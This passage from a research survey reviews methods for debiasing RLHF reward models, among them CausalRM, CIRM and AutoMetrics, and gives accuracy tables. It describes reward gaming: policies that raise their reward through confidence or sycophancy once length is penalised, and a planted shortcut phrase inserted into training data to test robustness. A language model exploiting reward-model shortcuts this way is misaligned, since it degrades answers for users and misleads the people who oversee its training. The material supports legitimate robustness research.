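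Accuracy on all pairs rose, although it might have been expected to fall because copying is a real sign of faithfulness. This may be because FactCC's training data, in which every exact copy counts as faithful, exaggerate the link between copying and faithfulness.

### Separating useful information from the rest

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient reversal without specifying a feature to remove. Its method, CausalRM, splits the reward model's internal representation into two parts. Only the first part determines the reward, and a penalty limits how much information it can hold. An adversary is trained to predict people's preferences from the second part, and its reversed gradient pushes information that helps with this prediction out of that part. Another network is trained to reconstruct the original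 representation from both parts, which keeps the model from discarding information altogether.

CausalRM chose the preferred response more often than standard training did, both on test data like its training data and on other datasets:

| Test | Standard training | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, familiar data | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| Mathematics, other datasets | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| Dialogue, familiar data | 70.6% | 72.3% |
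| Dialogue, other datasets | 59.7% | 62.3% |

The other mathematics datasets were easier than the familiar ones, so that row is weak evidence about difficult changes of domain. CausalRM also did worse than standard training on one of the familiar mathematics sets (58.4% against 60.2%).

In a more direct test, the researchers planted a shortcut by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred training responses and 20% of the rejected ones. When only one response in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one about 94% of the time. In the test data, 30% of both kinds of response had the phrase, so it did not help predict which response was preferred. Compared with models trained on clean data, the model with standard training scored 11.4 points lower on the familiar dialogue sets, and CausalRM scored 1.7 points lower.

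It isn't obvious why the method works. The adversary pushes anything that predicts preferences out of the second part, so the planted phrase, which predicts them very well, should have ended up in the part that sets the reward. The limit on information in that part might have kept the phrase out, but it applies to real signs of quality as well as spurious ones. The planted-phrase result is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that CausalRM will ignore other shortcuts.

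Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, measure whether a response fits its prompt. They train a small network to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the response, on the assumption that padding and flattery reveal little about what the user asked. When training the reward model, they give more weight to a preference if the preferred response allows a better reconstruction than the rejected one. Accuracy on RewardBench, an older reward-model benchmark, rose from 83.2% to 86.8%.

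The reconstruction network ranked original responses above stylistic rewrites 87.7% of the time, but it barely distinguished preferred responses from rejected ones. It also tends to rate refusals as off-topic, even when refusing is right. Lu and colleagues therefore switch the adjustment off when the preferred response fits the prompt much less well than the rejected one. Apart from this exception for a known problem, the method doesn't need a list of spurious features.

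### Correcting a finished reward model

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so some methods adjust an existing model's scores instead. The simplest subtracts a fixed amount for every character. A more flexible one estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares both with CIRM, which intervenes on individual neurons.

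CIRM uses 500 benchmark examples to find the neurons in a reward model whose activity correlates most strongly with length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text. When the model scores a new response, CIRM sets each of those neurons to its median activity, so it no longer carries information about the feature. CIRM changes fewer than 2% of the neurons. The table gives RM-Bench accuracy for two reward models, GRM and FsfairX.

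| Correction | GRM, Easy | GRM, Hard | GRM, overall | FsfairX, Easy | FsfairX, Hard | FsfairX, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Length curve | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| CIRM | 86.2% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Shinoda and colleagues present CIRM as avoiding the usual trade-off between Easy and Hard, which it does mainly by changing little. With CIRM, the gap between the two narrowed by about 2 points for GRM and widened slightly for FsfairX. The fixed penalty had the best overall accuracy for FsfairX and roughly tied with the length curve for GRM. The length curve reversed FsfairX's bias, making the model much better at recognising right answers when they were plain than when they were elaborate.

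The researchers then used the corrected GRM to choose training data for a Llama model. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compared the model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. The length penalty raised the length-adjusted win rate from 37.5% to 44.5% but lowered the unadjusted rate from 47.5% to 40.2%. CIRM raised the adjusted rate to 41.9% and the unadjusted rate to 50.1%. The drop in the unadjusted rate under the length penalty could mean that the penalty removed useful detail or that the judge was biased towards longer answers, and the comparison had no human ratings to distinguish the two.

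### When one correction strengthens another bias

A correction can work on the feature it targets and still make the final language model worse. Lamparth and colleagues call one such failure "reward bias substitution". Length, confidence and agreement with the user all carry some information about quality, and they correlate with each other. If a correction removes the reward for length, training can still raise the score by increasing confidence or agreement.

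Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of responses. A correction fitted to remove the link with length will look successful on that set by design. But training against the corrected reward moves the language model towards different responses, where the link may return or another feature may matter more. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on the fixed set can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every response is known. In their proof, the reward model, the correction and the fixed set stay the same, and changing only the starting language model produces outcomes ranging from success to substitution to overcorrection. The proof shows that such failures can be undetectable on the fixed set, but not how common they are.

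Their training experiment, mentioned earlier for its effect on confidence, subtracted λ × tokens/100 from the reward. With λ = 8, a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.8. The table compares results with the strongest penalty and with no penalty, each averaged over four training runs.

| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
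| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Trivia accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose only slightly, so a shift towards confidence may not explain the whole loss. Part of it may have come from shorter answers.

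Lamparth and colleagues also retested the length-curve correction on five reward models. When they pooled responses to many prompts, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. When they compared responses to the same prompt, the four newer models ended up favouring shorter ones, three of them more strongly than any length preference they had started with. On school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer responses. The same-prompt comparison matters more because reward models are used to choose between answers to the same request. For one model, using the corrected rewards to pick among several answers lowered mathematics accuracy by 3.6 points.

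The same researchers surveyed 30 published works on correcting preference-trained models. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, including two where the researchers found the drop in their own retests. Twelve reported better results from the optimised language model but didn't track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 didn't measure the optimised model's quality.

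They advise testing a correction by optimising against it with at least two unrelated language models, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. In their data from eight models, answers that sided with someone Reddit users had judged in the wrong were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophantic answers, although it didn't in their training experiment. Tracking more features takes more work and can reveal only shifts to the features being tracked.

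### Building an evaluator from fewer parts

With fewer than 100 ratings, a developer may do better to choose among existing evaluators than to train a new one. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this choice. A language model writes 17 task-specific judges, such as a rubric for the practical advice in a travel plan. The system adds these to a library of 48 published metrics, picks the 30 candidates that look most relevant and scores the rated outputs with each one. It then weights each candidate by its covariance with the human ratings, keeps the five with the largest weights, and refits. It discards any generated judge whose final weight is negative, since the language model wrote each judge to reward a good quality.

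The table shows Kendall correlations with human ratings on held-out examples, using Qwen-3-32B as the judge.

| Task | Rated examples | AutoMetrics | Prompted judge | Best existing metric | Small fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence simplification | 360 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 20,324 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Product descriptions | 100 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
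| Code completion | 5,204 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Travel planning | 72 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

AutoMetrics' lead over the best alternative is often small. Its performance also depends heavily on the language model, since its correlation on travel planning was −0.03 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

In tests on three of the tasks, performance levelled off at about 80 training ratings, which is still few enough for chance matches. By the earlier rule of thumb, the best of 30 useless metrics would have a correlation of about 0.29 with 80 ratings, and about 0.43 with the 37 training ratings for travel planning. On the two smallest datasets, Ryan and colleagues got better results from the generated judges alone than from the full library, and they suspect that some published metrics had matched the ratings by chance. The system therefore leaves out the library when a user supplies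 fewer than 80 ratings.

The paper calls the last three tasks out-of-distribution, meaning that nobody designed the library's metrics for them. AutoMetrics still learned its weights from ratings of the task it was tested on, so the results show that it can adapt to a new task with few ratings, but not whether an evaluator built for one domain would work in another.

### What the developer must know in advance

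Most of these remedies work only against a feature that someone has already identified.

| Remedy | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| More varied ratings | A guess at which domains, systems or raters will differ |
| Rebalancing, gradient reversal against density, CIRM | The feature and a way to measure it |
| Edited pairs | The feature and a way to change it without changing quality |
| Ties between separate outputs | Pairs that people consider equally good |
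| Weights from susceptibilities | A benchmark where the feature conflicts with correctness |
| CausalRM | No named feature, but settings that separate useful information from the rest |
| AutoMetrics | A task description and about 80 ratings from that task |

Ng and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an algorithm can recover all the information that is independent of a named feature and train the reward model on that alone. But in the two-feature example, quality correlates with length at 0.6, so a representation independent of length would lose the part of quality that correlates with length.

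Their alternative method, for when the spurious feature hasn't been named, keeps only what all the raters respond to, so it can't remove a spurious preference they all share. It also requires a record of who gave each rating, which is lost if a dataset keeps only average scores. The proof assumes that each rater's score is a weighted sum of underlying factors and that no rater ignores a real criterion. Their experiments tested only the version for a named feature.
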